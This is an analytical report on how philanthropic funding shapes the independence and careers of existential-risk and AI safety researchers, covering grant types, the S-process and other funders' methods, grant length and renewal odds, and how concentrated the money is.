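# How research funding shapes independence and careers in existential-risk fields

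## What existential-risk research is and how its researchers are paid

Existential-risk research is the study of events and processes that could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count, even if people went on living for a very long time afterwards. Much of the work concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics and nuclear war, though some researchers study climate change, volcanic eruptions or asteroid impacts. The related term "global catastrophic risk" covers disasters that humanity might well survive; one definition sets the threshold at the death of about a tenth of the world's population.

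In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) describe a small, fast-growing field that receives large amounts of money from wealthy individuals and philanthropic foundations. Many of its researchers are paid through fellowships, short grants or jobs at donor-funded non-profits, whereas a historian or a chemist would at least hope for a permanent academic post. This raises the question of how these arrangements affect researchers' independence and careers.

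### From concerned scientists to a donor-backed field

Most of the first people to warn of man-made extinction had other jobs, and their professional standing did not depend on the subject. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field up to 2020, begins the modern story with the atomic bomb. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others signed a manifesto against nuclear war, which led to the Pugwash Conferences on science and world affairs. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a model of "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun and harvests fail. Sagan took the idea to a mass-market magazine before the paper came out. He already had a scientific reputation and a television audience, so he could do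 this without much risk to his career.

Beard and Torres date the unified field to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered the various threats together and asked what they had in common. Bostrom was a transhumanist, someone who hopes that technology will let people outgrow their biological limits, and he counted losing that future as part of what was at stake. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford with part of a very large gift to the university from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. The money funded a few people for three years. Direct support ended in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, and other donors took over. Another early centre, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, was a non-profit that worked on AI outside any university.

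The field grew with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many of them adopted longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a leading priority because most people who will ever live may live then. Beard and Torres credit the movement with an influx of money that supported existing centres and helped to found new ones: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (2012), the Future of Life Institute (2014) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016). The money also reached older policy organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Members ranked causes by importance, tractability and neglect, which shaped where the money went. AI safety could rank above nuclear security or climate change, even if AI was no likelier to cause disaster, because so few people worked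 on it. Biological risks gained for the same reason.

A later group of researchers came from the earth sciences, disaster studies and public policy. They care less about maximising future value and more about how fragile systems fail together. Beard and Torres place themselves in this group, and their history of the field is partly an argument for its approach. They estimate, from their impression as insiders rather than from a survey, that perhaps a significant majority of the field's scholars were longtermist effective altruists.

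The field now has four main branches. AI safety covers both the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend (often called alignment) and the governance of those who build them. Biosecurity covers the prevention and containment of dangerous outbreaks, especially deliberate or accidental ones. Nuclear risk is the oldest branch. It has its own institutions, and many of their staff might not call themselves existential-risk researchers. General existential-risk studies covers questions that the other branches share, such as how to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

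### The ways of being paid

A researcher could, in principle, do the same piece of research under any of eight kinds of post or grant. The terms below are typical, but individual contracts vary a good deal.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the topic | How long the money lasts | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent or tenured university post | The researcher, broadly within the subject of the post | Until retirement | The university, with difficulty |
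| Fixed-term university post | The researcher and the head of the group, within the terms of the grant | Often two or three years | The university or the group, by not renewing; the funder, by not paying again |
| Doctoral or postdoctoral fellowship | The researcher, with a supervisor or host | Three years or more for a doctorate, one to three for a postdoc | The university, for poor progress; otherwise the term runs out |
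| Training fellowship | The mentor and the fellow | Weeks or months | The programme; otherwise the term runs out |
| Individual grant | The applicant proposes, the funder accepts or declines | Months to a year or two | The funder, by declining to renew |
| Salaried post at a donor-funded non-profit | The organisation's leaders, within what donors will support | Open-ended on paper, but only while donations last | The employer, and indirectly its donors |
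| Government institute | Officials, following ministers' priorities | A fixed term or a civil-service career | The employer; a new government may drop the programme |
| AI company | Management, with more latitude for senior researchers | Open-ended | The company, sometimes at short notice |

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were employees of Oxford University on contracts of two or three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a retrospective by one of its first researchers, explains that Oxford could hardly ever dismiss anyone, so a short contract was the only way to take a chance on an unusual candidate. Sandberg roughly estimates that the institute offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. He sees it as a benefit that this selected for people who loved the work over careerists. Presumably it also selected for people who could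 afford to be out of a job in three years.

From 2018 FHI also paid for doctoral scholarships, and it opened a Research Scholars Programme that gave promising young researchers two years at the institute. It took interns and summer fellows too. These shorter positions resemble what the field now calls a fellowship, which is a fixed-term, paid position to do or learn research, usually with a mentor and without a promise of a job. Even a short stay can produce research. Sandberg mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked with the economist Philip Trammell during his internship on how economic growth interacts with existential risk.

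In this field, an "independent researcher" is someone who does research on a grant and isn't employed by a university, non-profit, government or company. The term describes their employment status, and they may still depend heavily on one funder's opinion of their next grant application even if nobody assigns them tasks.

Staff salaries at a non-profit are usually soft money, which lasts only as long as outside grants do. The staff's job security therefore depends collectively on the organisation's runway, which is how long it can operate on the money it has. Two non-profits with equal budgets can differ in how freely they change direction, because an organisation can spend general support as it sees fit, while a project grant pays for a stated piece of work.

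Researchers move between these arrangements. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a reported history in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ough writes that the alignment researcher Jan Leike worked at FHI and later at the AI companies OpenAI, where he was head of alignment, and Anthropic. Several of FHI's junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy.

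### Why so few have conventional posts

Universities mostly hire and fund by discipline, and existential risk does not belong to one. According to Sandberg, academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and FHI began with none of these. The philosopher and lawyer Karin Kuhlemann, whose work Beard and Torres discuss, argues that studying slow, messy dangers such as soil erosion takes many disciplines at once, which fits badly with how research centres organise themselves and raise money. The literature stayed small as a result, and Bostrom observed in 2013 that scholars had published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction.

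The field's early researchers received some public money, but for neighbouring subjects. The first major project of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. The European Research Council later funded FHI's work on decisions under radical uncertainty. Neither grant came from a programme dedicated to existential risk, and for years researchers who wanted to study extinction itself had few funding sources except private donations.

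Academic hiring was also slow. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford's philosophy faculty thought in terms of replacing a teacher of ancient philosophy forty years from now, while FHI wanted to change its agenda as the world changed. Sandberg said it was nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments from outside philosophy. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. During the COVID-19 pandemic, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit was offered philanthropic money to expand a forecasting project, but the expansion never happened, in part because the university could not easily accept a grant meant for hiring outside software engineers.

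These stories come largely from one side of a dispute that ended with the institute's closure in 2024. Sandberg says his account is not unbiased. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received only its general statement. *Asterisk* discloses that it takes money from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was also FHI's most important donor under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy. But the mismatch of timescales exists regardless of who behaved badly, because a faculty that fills posts for decades has good reason to be slow to open one in a subject that may look quite different in five years.

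Some researchers chose to work outside conventional academic posts. FHI's staff had no teaching duties and felt less and less pressure to publish in the traditional way, and for some that made up for a temporary contract and an ugly office.

### What independence consists of

Intellectual independence here means four freedoms: to choose one's questions, to reach and publish unwelcome findings, to criticise people in public (including funders), and to leave without ruin. A researcher can have some of these freedoms without the others.

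Funding's influence is easiest to observe in the choice of research question. In its first years FHI had little unrestricted money, so its researchers applied for academic grants and then did the work those grants required. According to a comment from the time, which Sandberg reprints and which was written with potential donors in mind, chasing "academic funding pots" forced the institute into less relevant work. Sandberg writes that unrestricted funding from Open Philanthropy later let the institute expand its research as it thought best. But Open Philanthropy already shared the institute's mission, and when funder and researcher agree from the start, it is hard to tell how free the researcher would have been to pursue questions the funder disliked.

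Freedom of findings means that, once the research question has been chosen, a researcher can report whatever answer she reaches without being penalised for it. Suppose a foundation with a large biosecurity programme pays her to estimate the chance that a pandemic causes human extinction, and her honest estimate is so low that the programme looks misdirected. She has this freedom if she can publish the estimate as prominently as she would have published an alarming one, and can expect her next funding application to be treated the same way.

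Researchers may publish all their results and still avoid criticizing their funders. In discussing effective altruism's influence on the field, Beard and Torres raise the possibility that scholars held back criticism for fear that resources would go elsewhere. This is difficult to establish because unvoiced criticism leaves no record.

The freedom of a person or group to leave depends on what they can take with them. FHI's AI governance team, by then its largest, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's administrative restrictions and became a non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. It took with it an established name, a staff and expertise in a subject that was in demand. A researcher with an equally good reason to leave may be unable to if she is eight months into a one-year grant, has six weeks of savings and works in a specialism with only one funder.

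## How funders choose, and what incentives follow

Whether that researcher gets a second year of funding depends on who reads her application and how the funder turns their opinions into a grant. Funders in this field make these decisions in four main ways, often in combination.

### Programme staff, committees and regrantors

A large foundation usually employs programme staff, each responsible for an area such as biosecurity or AI governance. Coefficient Giving works largely this way. A programme officer reads the area's research, goes to its workshops and asks people she trusts who is good. When she finds a promising person or a gap that someone should fill, she discusses a plan and a budget with the possible grantee. She then writes up the case, and a senior colleague or the donor approves it. Smaller funders sometimes do the same. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application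 Announcements* describe an Initiative Committee, set up in 2024, that makes grants without receiving or requiring applications. (The fund, SFF for short, mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.)

A program officer who stays in her job can follow a grantee for years and notice when a project needs money early. But someone outside her circle, unlike a rejected applicant, may never learn that there was a funding decision to make.

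A committee that reads open applications is easier to approach. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and gives much of the money to individuals, has a small committee, and many of its members work part-time. On committees of this kind, one member typically investigates an application and the others score it or vote. They have a few hours at most for each case, so they rely on what an applicant can show on paper. The Long-Term Future Fund has published fictionalised versions of nine applications that it narrowly accepted or rejected, and all nine include a track record, such as published papers, agencies advised or a student group that grew tenfold. The fund changed the details to protect applicants, so these examples are only a rough guide. But they were borderline cases, so a newcomer with a good idea and no track record would presumably have done worse.

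In regranting, a donor chooses individuals, called regrantors, and sets their budgets, but leaves the decision on each grant to them. A regrantor looks for projects or receives requests, decides alone which to fund, and asks the donor's organisation to pay. This can be quick because there is no vote.

Alongside its main process, the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes early grants throughout the year. Jaan Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers appoints "Speculators", who can approve these grants and may stay anonymous. According to the fund's rules for 2026, most organisations get the money within a month of approval. The fund later tops up Speculators' budgets when it settles these grants in a full round, which gives Speculators some reason to guess what the next evaluators will like.

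Speculators also influence who enters the main process, because only applicants who receive one of their grants are guaranteed a place. The fund reassures applicants that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant. This figure does not show how hard the grants are to get, because most applicants who did not get one were never evaluated.

### The S-process

SFF chooses grants mainly through the S-process, short for "simulation process". Several evaluators, called Recommenders, each state how much they value funding each applicant. The donor states how much he values deferring to each evaluator, and an algorithm calculates the grants from these values.

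The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) has each evaluator assign a marginal value function to every application she cares about. This is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. An algorithm then simulates the grants by having the evaluators take turns, each time giving some money to the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator values most. Everyone sees the results. The evaluators vote on which disagreements to discuss, argue, change their curves and run the simulation again until the last meeting, when their inputs become final. Meanwhile, the donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much each can allocate. He can still adjust the grants at the end.

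An invented example shows why the turns matter. Two evaluators, Ada and Ben, have $200,000 to give away in $50,000 slices. The donor trusts them equally, so each allocates two slices. Three applicants have each asked for $100,000. The table gives the value each evaluator puts on each applicant's first and second slices.

| Applicant | Ada | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training programme | 6, then 5 | 9, then 7 | 7.5, then 6 |
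| Policy institute | 5, then 4 | 8, then 6 | 6.5, then 5 |
| Theory group | 9, then 8 | 0, then 0 | 4.5, then 4 |

If a committee funded the four slices with the highest averages, it would choose the two for the training programme (7.5 and 6) and the two for the policy institute (6.5 and 5). Each of those applicants would get $100,000, and the theory group would get nothing.

Under the S-process, Ada goes first and gives a slice to the theory group, which she values at 9. Ben gives one to the training programme. On her second turn, Ada completes the theory group's grant because its second slice is worth 8 to her, while a second slice for the training programme or a first for the policy institute is worth 5. Ben then funds the policy institute, his best remaining option. The theory group ends with $100,000 and the others with $50,000 each. Ben's opinion of the theory group made no difference.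 Ada would have made the same choices even if he had thought it harmful and scored it at minus 5.

The S-process uses only each evaluator's own ranking of slices, so it would give the same grants if Ada multiplied all her numbers by ten. A plain average would shift money towards her favourites. An evaluator therefore gains nothing by exaggerating everything, but she can gain by understating a shared favourite. If Ada expects Ben to fund the training programme, she can mark it down and save her turns for something only she likes.

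However, the outcome depends heavily on the donor's trust. If he gave Ben three of the four slices, the theory group would get $50,000. If he gave Ben all four, the group would get nothing, the same outcome as the committee's.

Real rounds show the same pattern on a larger scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says the system favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over projects that all of them like. Twelve evaluators worked in three tracks, named Main, Freedom and Fairness. The organisers also simulated a thirteenth evaluator, whose curves averaged those of the others with equal influence for each, and gave it a share of the money. Of the 88 recommendations in the published table, 57 include nothing from this average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was recommended for about $1.6 million, of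 which $1.56 million came from the Freedom track, $46,000 from the Main track and nothing from the average. The company Ovelle Bio was recommended for $667,000, even though at least two evaluators publicly disowned that recommendation.

A zero from the simulated average evaluator is weaker evidence of a refusal than it looks, because that evaluator took turns with the others and had only about a tenth of the money. If the Freedom track had already given an institute most of what it could use, more money would have had little value by any evaluator's measure. By contrast, more than half of the $756,000 recommended for the Centre for the Governance of AI came from the simulated average.

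Because the curves extend beyond the amounts actually given, the organisers can also work out what a larger budget would have funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the results of running the same curves with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. The AI testing organisation METR would have received $220,000 more with the extra $5 million and $1.21 million more with the extra $15 million. An association for safe and ethical AI that is not on the published list of grants would have received $360,000 with the extra $5 million. A refusal can therefore mean that the money ran out, which is useful for other donors to know. The $15 million simulation needed some guesswork because Tallinn had said how far he would defer to each evaluator only for the first extra $5 million.

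A researcher with an unpopular agenda may need only one admirer among the evaluators, who change from round to round. This seems to allow more independence than a committee that averages its members' views. But the donor must have invited that admirer and trust them with money, and the application has to get past a Speculator first.

### An evaluator's complaint and the organiser's answer

The method is also demanding for the people who run it. During the 2026 round, an evaluator identified in the comments only as Zach published a critique called *SFF is very suboptimal*. He found the basic idea attractive but thought it was badly implemented.

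The fund had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took one evaluator much longer. He had to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each, and score his interest in each one. He believes he read no application in full. Evaluators often worked from AI-written summaries, and most had never done the job before. The process runs once a year, and applicants waited five months after the deadline for a decision. No one was responsible for following applicants from year to year, and evaluators paid too little attention to how soon an applicant would run out of money.

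Zach's most serious complaint was about the value curves, because they are the algorithm's only information about an evaluator's opinions. One experienced evaluator's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. When Zach objected, the evaluator changed them. Zach thought most such errors were harder to spot, and he suspected that several evaluators had left the settings for matching grants at their defaults. Another evaluator from the round replied that he might be the person with the $1.7 million limit, that the figure made more sense in context, and that he endorsed all of Zach's post.

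The fund's organiser, Ethan, corrected several points. Evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but form opinions on only 50. The software let them divide the proposals among themselves. Staff had chosen the applications' short names, which Zach had blamed on AI. The edit log showed four cases in which the software had damaged Zach's notes. On speed, Ethan pointed to the Speculators, who had approved over $8 million in April and May, and argued that a shorter form would attract more careless applications. He did not dispute the five months or the complaint about the curves.

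Even with the lighter requirement, an evaluator who spent all 30 hours on 50 applications would have 36 minutes for each, less any time spent in meetings. That would probably be too little to check an unfamiliar research agenda, so she would likely rely on the applicant's reputation and on what colleagues had heard. Zach's verdict was milder than his title suggests. He guessed that the grants achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. However, he wrote before Tallinn had decided on that year's grants, and he based his judgment partly on earlier rounds.

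### How a funder's views reach researchers

Under all four methods, the donor keeps a good deal of influence and can affect a field's conclusions without telling researchers what to write.

Selection alone can make funded researchers more likely than applicants to share a funder's views. For example, a funder that thinks AI is the greatest existential risk might receive 100 applications, half of them from people who agree. If it approves 40% of those and 10% of the others, it will support 25 people, 20 of whom share its view. A survey of the funded researchers would then find 80% agreement on a question that split the applicants evenly, even if everyone answered frankly and nobody had changed their mind. The effect can compound over time, because funders recruit evaluators from the people they have funded. Two of the evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main Track in 2025, Malo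 Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received the third-largest recommendation in the fund's table. Almost all of that money came from a different track, and in earlier rounds the fund did not let evaluators fund organisations where they had a conflict of interest. In a field this small, though, qualified evaluators with no ties to any applicant would be hard to find.

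Anticipation changes what a given person writes. A grantee who needs a renewal guesses what the funder would like to read and perhaps drops the chapter that questions the funder's priorities. Her guess may be wrong, and the funder may never hear of the chapter. In principle, one could distinguish this from selection by following the same people over time. A researcher who had been holding back should change her topics or tone once she has secure funding, while one chosen for her sincere views should carry on as before. The way the funder makes decisions probably matters too. A grantee can study the known tastes of a single programme officer, but it is harder to write for a panel whose members change every round.

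Funders also set agendas openly, through calls for proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a Freedom track for work on how to avoid concentrations of authority, and a Fairness track for work on how AI could help people with little power. For 2026 it added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The organisers hope these will reach projects that earlier rounds seldom supported, so calls can broaden the range of work in a field as well as direct it.

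In 2025 about 45% of the recommended money went to applications that flagged the fairness theme, the freedom theme or both. This figure does not distinguish applicants who had changed their research from those who had only ticked a box, which had no downside and might win the attention of more evaluators. The announced budgets were a poor guide to the amounts recommended. The Freedom evaluators' budget was estimated at $2 million to $4 million, but they recommended about $14 million.

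The last argument concerns bargaining power. A grantee with only one likely source of money has to weigh every disagreement with her funder against her income, while a grantee with two can refuse one funder's conditions or criticise it in public and still expect to pay her rent. The number of funders in a field can overstate the number of separate donors. In 2023, Lightspeed Grants ran at the same time as a Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round, with different evaluators, but Tallinn was the largest donor to both. SFF explained that the organisers settled the Lightspeed grants first and took them into account in the SFF round, to avoid over-funding anyone who had applied to both. Tallinn also gave money to the Long-Term Future Fund that year, so a researcher could have applied to all three and been relying on the same donor each time.

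If donors try to avoid waste by dividing up the field, each dollar may well do more good, but each organisation ends up with only one funder. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, is often happy for other donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support projects it won't fund, as Zach notes in *SFF is very suboptimal*.

One stated aim of SFF's matching pledges is to make grantees more independent. Since 2025, applicants have been able to take part of their grant as a pledge that Tallinn pays only in proportion to what others give, and SFF's algorithm favours applicants who choose this. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a rate of 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it has to raise about $2.8 million elsewhere to claim its full $696,000. But a group with no other supporters, which has the least independence to begin with, gets nothing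 from its pledge.

### The case for letting donors choose

None of this shows that donors are doing anything wrong. Someone who gives to a malaria charity has no duty to support critics of bed nets, and a donor who believes that engineered pandemics threaten civilisation may reasonably hire people to prevent them. A funder may also prefer people who share its views because they are better at the work. If the case for worrying about a risk is sound, understanding it is part of being competent, and agreement among grantees is no more suspicious than agreement among astronomers that the Earth orbits the Sun.

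Universities also enforce conformity. Peer reviewers tend to have built their careers on existing methods, and some compete with the people they review. Young academics spend years writing what senior colleagues will respect, in the hope of getting tenure. Most never get it, and those who do may by then have lost the habit of asking odd questions. For example, private donors paid for much of the existential-risk field when academic funders mostly would not. A rule that donors must follow expert consensus would have stopped the field at the start. An openly partisan funder also has an advantage over a committee that believes itself neutral, because readers can allow for a bias they know about.

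This defence is convincing that donors are entitled to choose as they do, but it does less to address how much the field's conclusions are worth as evidence. An economist rejected by one department can try hundreds of others, run by different factions, and tenure eventually frees her from having to please any of them. A researcher on existential risk may have only a handful of potential funders, who read the same forums and ask each other for references, and she has to keep seeking renewals throughout her career. When most funded researchers agree with most funders, an outsider should ask how many people who disagreed applied and what happened to them.

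### How the length of a grant matters

Researchers on shorter grants face these pressures more often. Five of the Long-Term Future Fund's nine fictionalised example grants pay for less than a year of work, including $60,000 for six months of independent research on deception in AI systems and $25,000 for four months to finish a book on international law. The longest is $175,000 for three years of doctoral work.

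Shorter grants can reduce job security, as a simple example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher has an 80% chance of success at every renewal, whatever the length of the grant. To stay funded for two unbroken years on six-month grants, she needs three renewals, so her chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. On one-year grants she needs only one renewal, so her chance is 80%.

| Length of each grant | Chance of two unbroken years | Chance of four unbroken years |
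|---|---|---|
| Six months | 51% (three renewals) | 21% (seven renewals) |
| One year | 80% (one renewal) | 51% (three renewals) |
| Two years | 100% (no renewals) | 80% (one renewal) |

A funder making six-month grants would have to approve about 93% of renewals to offer the same two-year security. If it approves 80%, half of its grantees lose funding within two years, even though each decision may feel generous to the funder.

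The model leaves out several things that matter in practice, including other funders. If a second funder decides independently and also approves 80% of renewals, the researcher loses her funding at a given renewal only if both refuse, and her chance of two years on six-month grants rises to 88%. If the second funder always follows the first, her chance stays at 51%. With most real pairs of funders, it is probably between the two, and closer to 51% when they share a donor or rely on the same referees.

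Savings also raise her chance of getting through the two years. If she can live for six months without a grant and then reapply with the same chance of success, she gets through unless she fails twice, which makes her overall chance 90%. In the model, half a year's savings raise her chance more than a second funder does. This gives people from richer families an advantage.

Refusals also cluster on particular people. If half of all grantees have a 95% chance at each renewal and the other half 65%, the average is still 80% for a first renewal, but about 57% of all grantees last two years on six-month grants. The half with better odds are fairly safe, while most of the others leave. A funder might defend short grants much as Sandberg defended short contracts at Oxford, by arguing that the same money reaches more newcomers and that the funder can stop early when a project fails.

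That defence assumes that the funder has seen some work before it decides on the renewal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its 2026 main round on 22 April, planned to announce its recommendations in September and expected to pay by the end of the year. Someone on a six-month grant who relied on that round for a second grant might have to apply before the first had begun.

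## What grant records show about who pays, how much and for whom

A refusal hurts an applicant less when more funders could pay for the same work. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026, lists thirteen funders of AI safety. Manifund is one of them, because it runs a website where people post proposals publicly and regrantors or other donors choose which to support. The bulletin's figures for 2025 combine published grants with estimates, and those for 2026 are expectations.

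| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026, expected | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation with money mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m | $1,000m | No, but issues calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | $60m | $200m | No |
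| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30m | $100m | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with more than a dozen donors | Not listed | $100m | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Runs the S-process for Tallinn and, in 2026, Moskovitz | $35m | $64m | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | New platform that runs a version of the S-process for several donors | $0 | $45m | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | About $15m | $40m | No |
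| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m | No |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that now makes grants | $0 | $11m | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | Not listed | About $10m | Yes |
| Manifund | Public funding platform | $6m | $8m | Yes |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | Pooled donations for early-stage work | $1.2m | $4m | Yes |
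| Total | | $566m | $1,852m | |

The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, which is 8% of the total and about the same share as in 2025. Coefficient Giving mostly takes applications through calls on particular subjects, and several of the other large funders look for grantees themselves. Someone with an unusual project whom the funders don't know can therefore apply for only a small part of the money.

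### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient gave about 72% of the listed total in 2025 and expects to give about 54% in 2026. To account for how the other funders divide the rest, economists often use the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of every funder's squared share. A single funder gives an index of 1, and ten equal funders give 0.1. The index for 2025 is 0.54, with 0.52 from Coefficient (0.72 squared) and 0.02 from the seven other funders with listed amounts. The index for 2026 is 0.33. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration, which is just under two for 2025 and three for 2026.

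The improvement depends heavily on funders' plans. Four funders (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis) account for about three-quarters of the 2026 money that doesn't come from Coefficient, and none of their figures is a total of published grants. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but had not published a list of them by November. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page it has since taken down, and an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) listed $350 million for the same year. Macroscopic's "up to $100m" also covers animal welfare. The Astralis figure comes from a job advertisement. If these four gave half of what Manifund expects, Coefficient's share would be about 65% and the index 0.45.

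Manifund's figures for Coefficient don't match Coefficient's own. For 2025, Manifund added up the public lists for two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks generally ($85 million). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. Using this figure lowers Coefficient's share of the 2025 total only to 69%, and the index to 0.50. Manifund describes the $1 billion for 2026 as money for catastrophic risks in general, but Coefficient's post says its AI work alone is on track to pass $1 billion, with biosecurity on top. In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work, about as much as in the whole of 2025.

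A commitment can cover several years. Coefficient's 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Some listed money may never arrive. The table's figure of $34.33 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations includes about $9.7 million in matching pledges, which depend on outside donations.

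The public lists are also incomplete. Coefficient Giving's list omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025, while the public list has 189 for its entire AI fund. Commenters on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) warned that recent totals can depend on when each organisation publishes its grants.

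Manifund's Trace database held more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders by November 2026. *Announcing Trace* explains that the database includes rough estimates where funders publish nothing. AI assigned most of the cause-area labels, and Manifund (2026) cautions that some may be wrong. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which publishes no yearly figures, Trace itemises only 9% of an estimated $47 million. These gaps barely affect the concentration figures, though, because any plausible error in a small fund's total is tiny next to Coefficient's total.

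Some rows count the same money twice. Coefficient supports BlueDot, which makes grants of its own, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pays some of its grants through Manifund. Moskovitz also gives outside Coefficient. He provided $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round at Lightcone Commons. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient's AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that he expected around $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone. With that figure, moving Moskovitz's other gifts to the same row raises its share to about 56% and the index to 0.35.

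SFF and Lightcone Commons are two of the few places that take general applications, and the largest donor in the field now has money in both. Evaluators still choose the grants there, so a researcher turned down by Coefficient's staff could still get a grant from either.

These shares cover only the philanthropy on Manifund's list. They leave out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams and most government money, so a researcher willing to work for a company has more options than the index suggests.

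### What individuals receive

For years, people without an employer often applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, worth about $5 million to $6 million a year. In 2025 it made 20, worth $1.2 million. Its managers closed it in August 2026, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* lists legal difficulties with grants to individuals among the reasons. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants, averaging about $43,000 and totaling just under $35 million. That total is less than a quarter of what Coefficient gave Resolution in one grant.

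The fund had for some time been less independent of large donors than its size suggested. In the payout report *December 2021*, Bergal guessed that smaller donors would no longer be able to support the fund's grantmaking and that it would rely mainly on larger funders.

BlueDot Impact has taken over much of this role. Manifund counted 1,276 BlueDot grants by 1 November 2026, worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them from that year. But 1,181 of these were Rapid Grants, which averaged just under $3,000. That can be enough to finish a project, but not to live on for long. According to *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, the first 77 totalled little more than $50,000, and most paid for computing and software credits for people running small experiments.

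The other 95 were Career Transition Grants, which averaged about $59,000. BlueDot launched them in May 2026, so it was approving about 190 a year, close to the top of the Long-Term Future Fund's old range. The exact count is uncertain, because BlueDot Impact's *Grants* page lists 1,359 Rapid Grants, more than Manifund does, but only 84 Career Transition Grants. On either count, support for individuals recovered in 2026 from a low level in 2025, when BlueDot's grants totaled less than $10,000.

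Coefficient Giving had run a career programme similar to BlueDot's for years. Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* (2025) records $6.7 million for individuals from 2022 to 2024. BlueDot gave $5.65 million in about six months. In May 2026, Coefficient announced that the two organisations would jointly evaluate applications to Coefficient's programme for several weeks, with Coefficient making the final decisions. In September it handed the programme to BlueDot with a grant to support it. Coefficient had already given BlueDot $25.6 million in general support over three years. Applicants now deal with BlueDot's staff and have one programme to apply to instead of two, but much of the money still comes from Coefficient.

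The terms differ a good deal between programmes.

| Programme | What it pays for | Size | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Small projects, events, travel | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | A period of full-time work towards a career in the field | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 2 weeks |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | The first 6 to 12 months of a new project or organisation | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks |
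| Falcon Fund, run through Manifund | Projects proposed in public | Mostly $25,000 to $150,000 | About a week |
| Transformative AI Fund | Early-stage work by individuals and organisations | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks, recently longer |
| SFF main round, 2026 | Mostly organisations | Average about $549,000 | About 5 months after the deadline |

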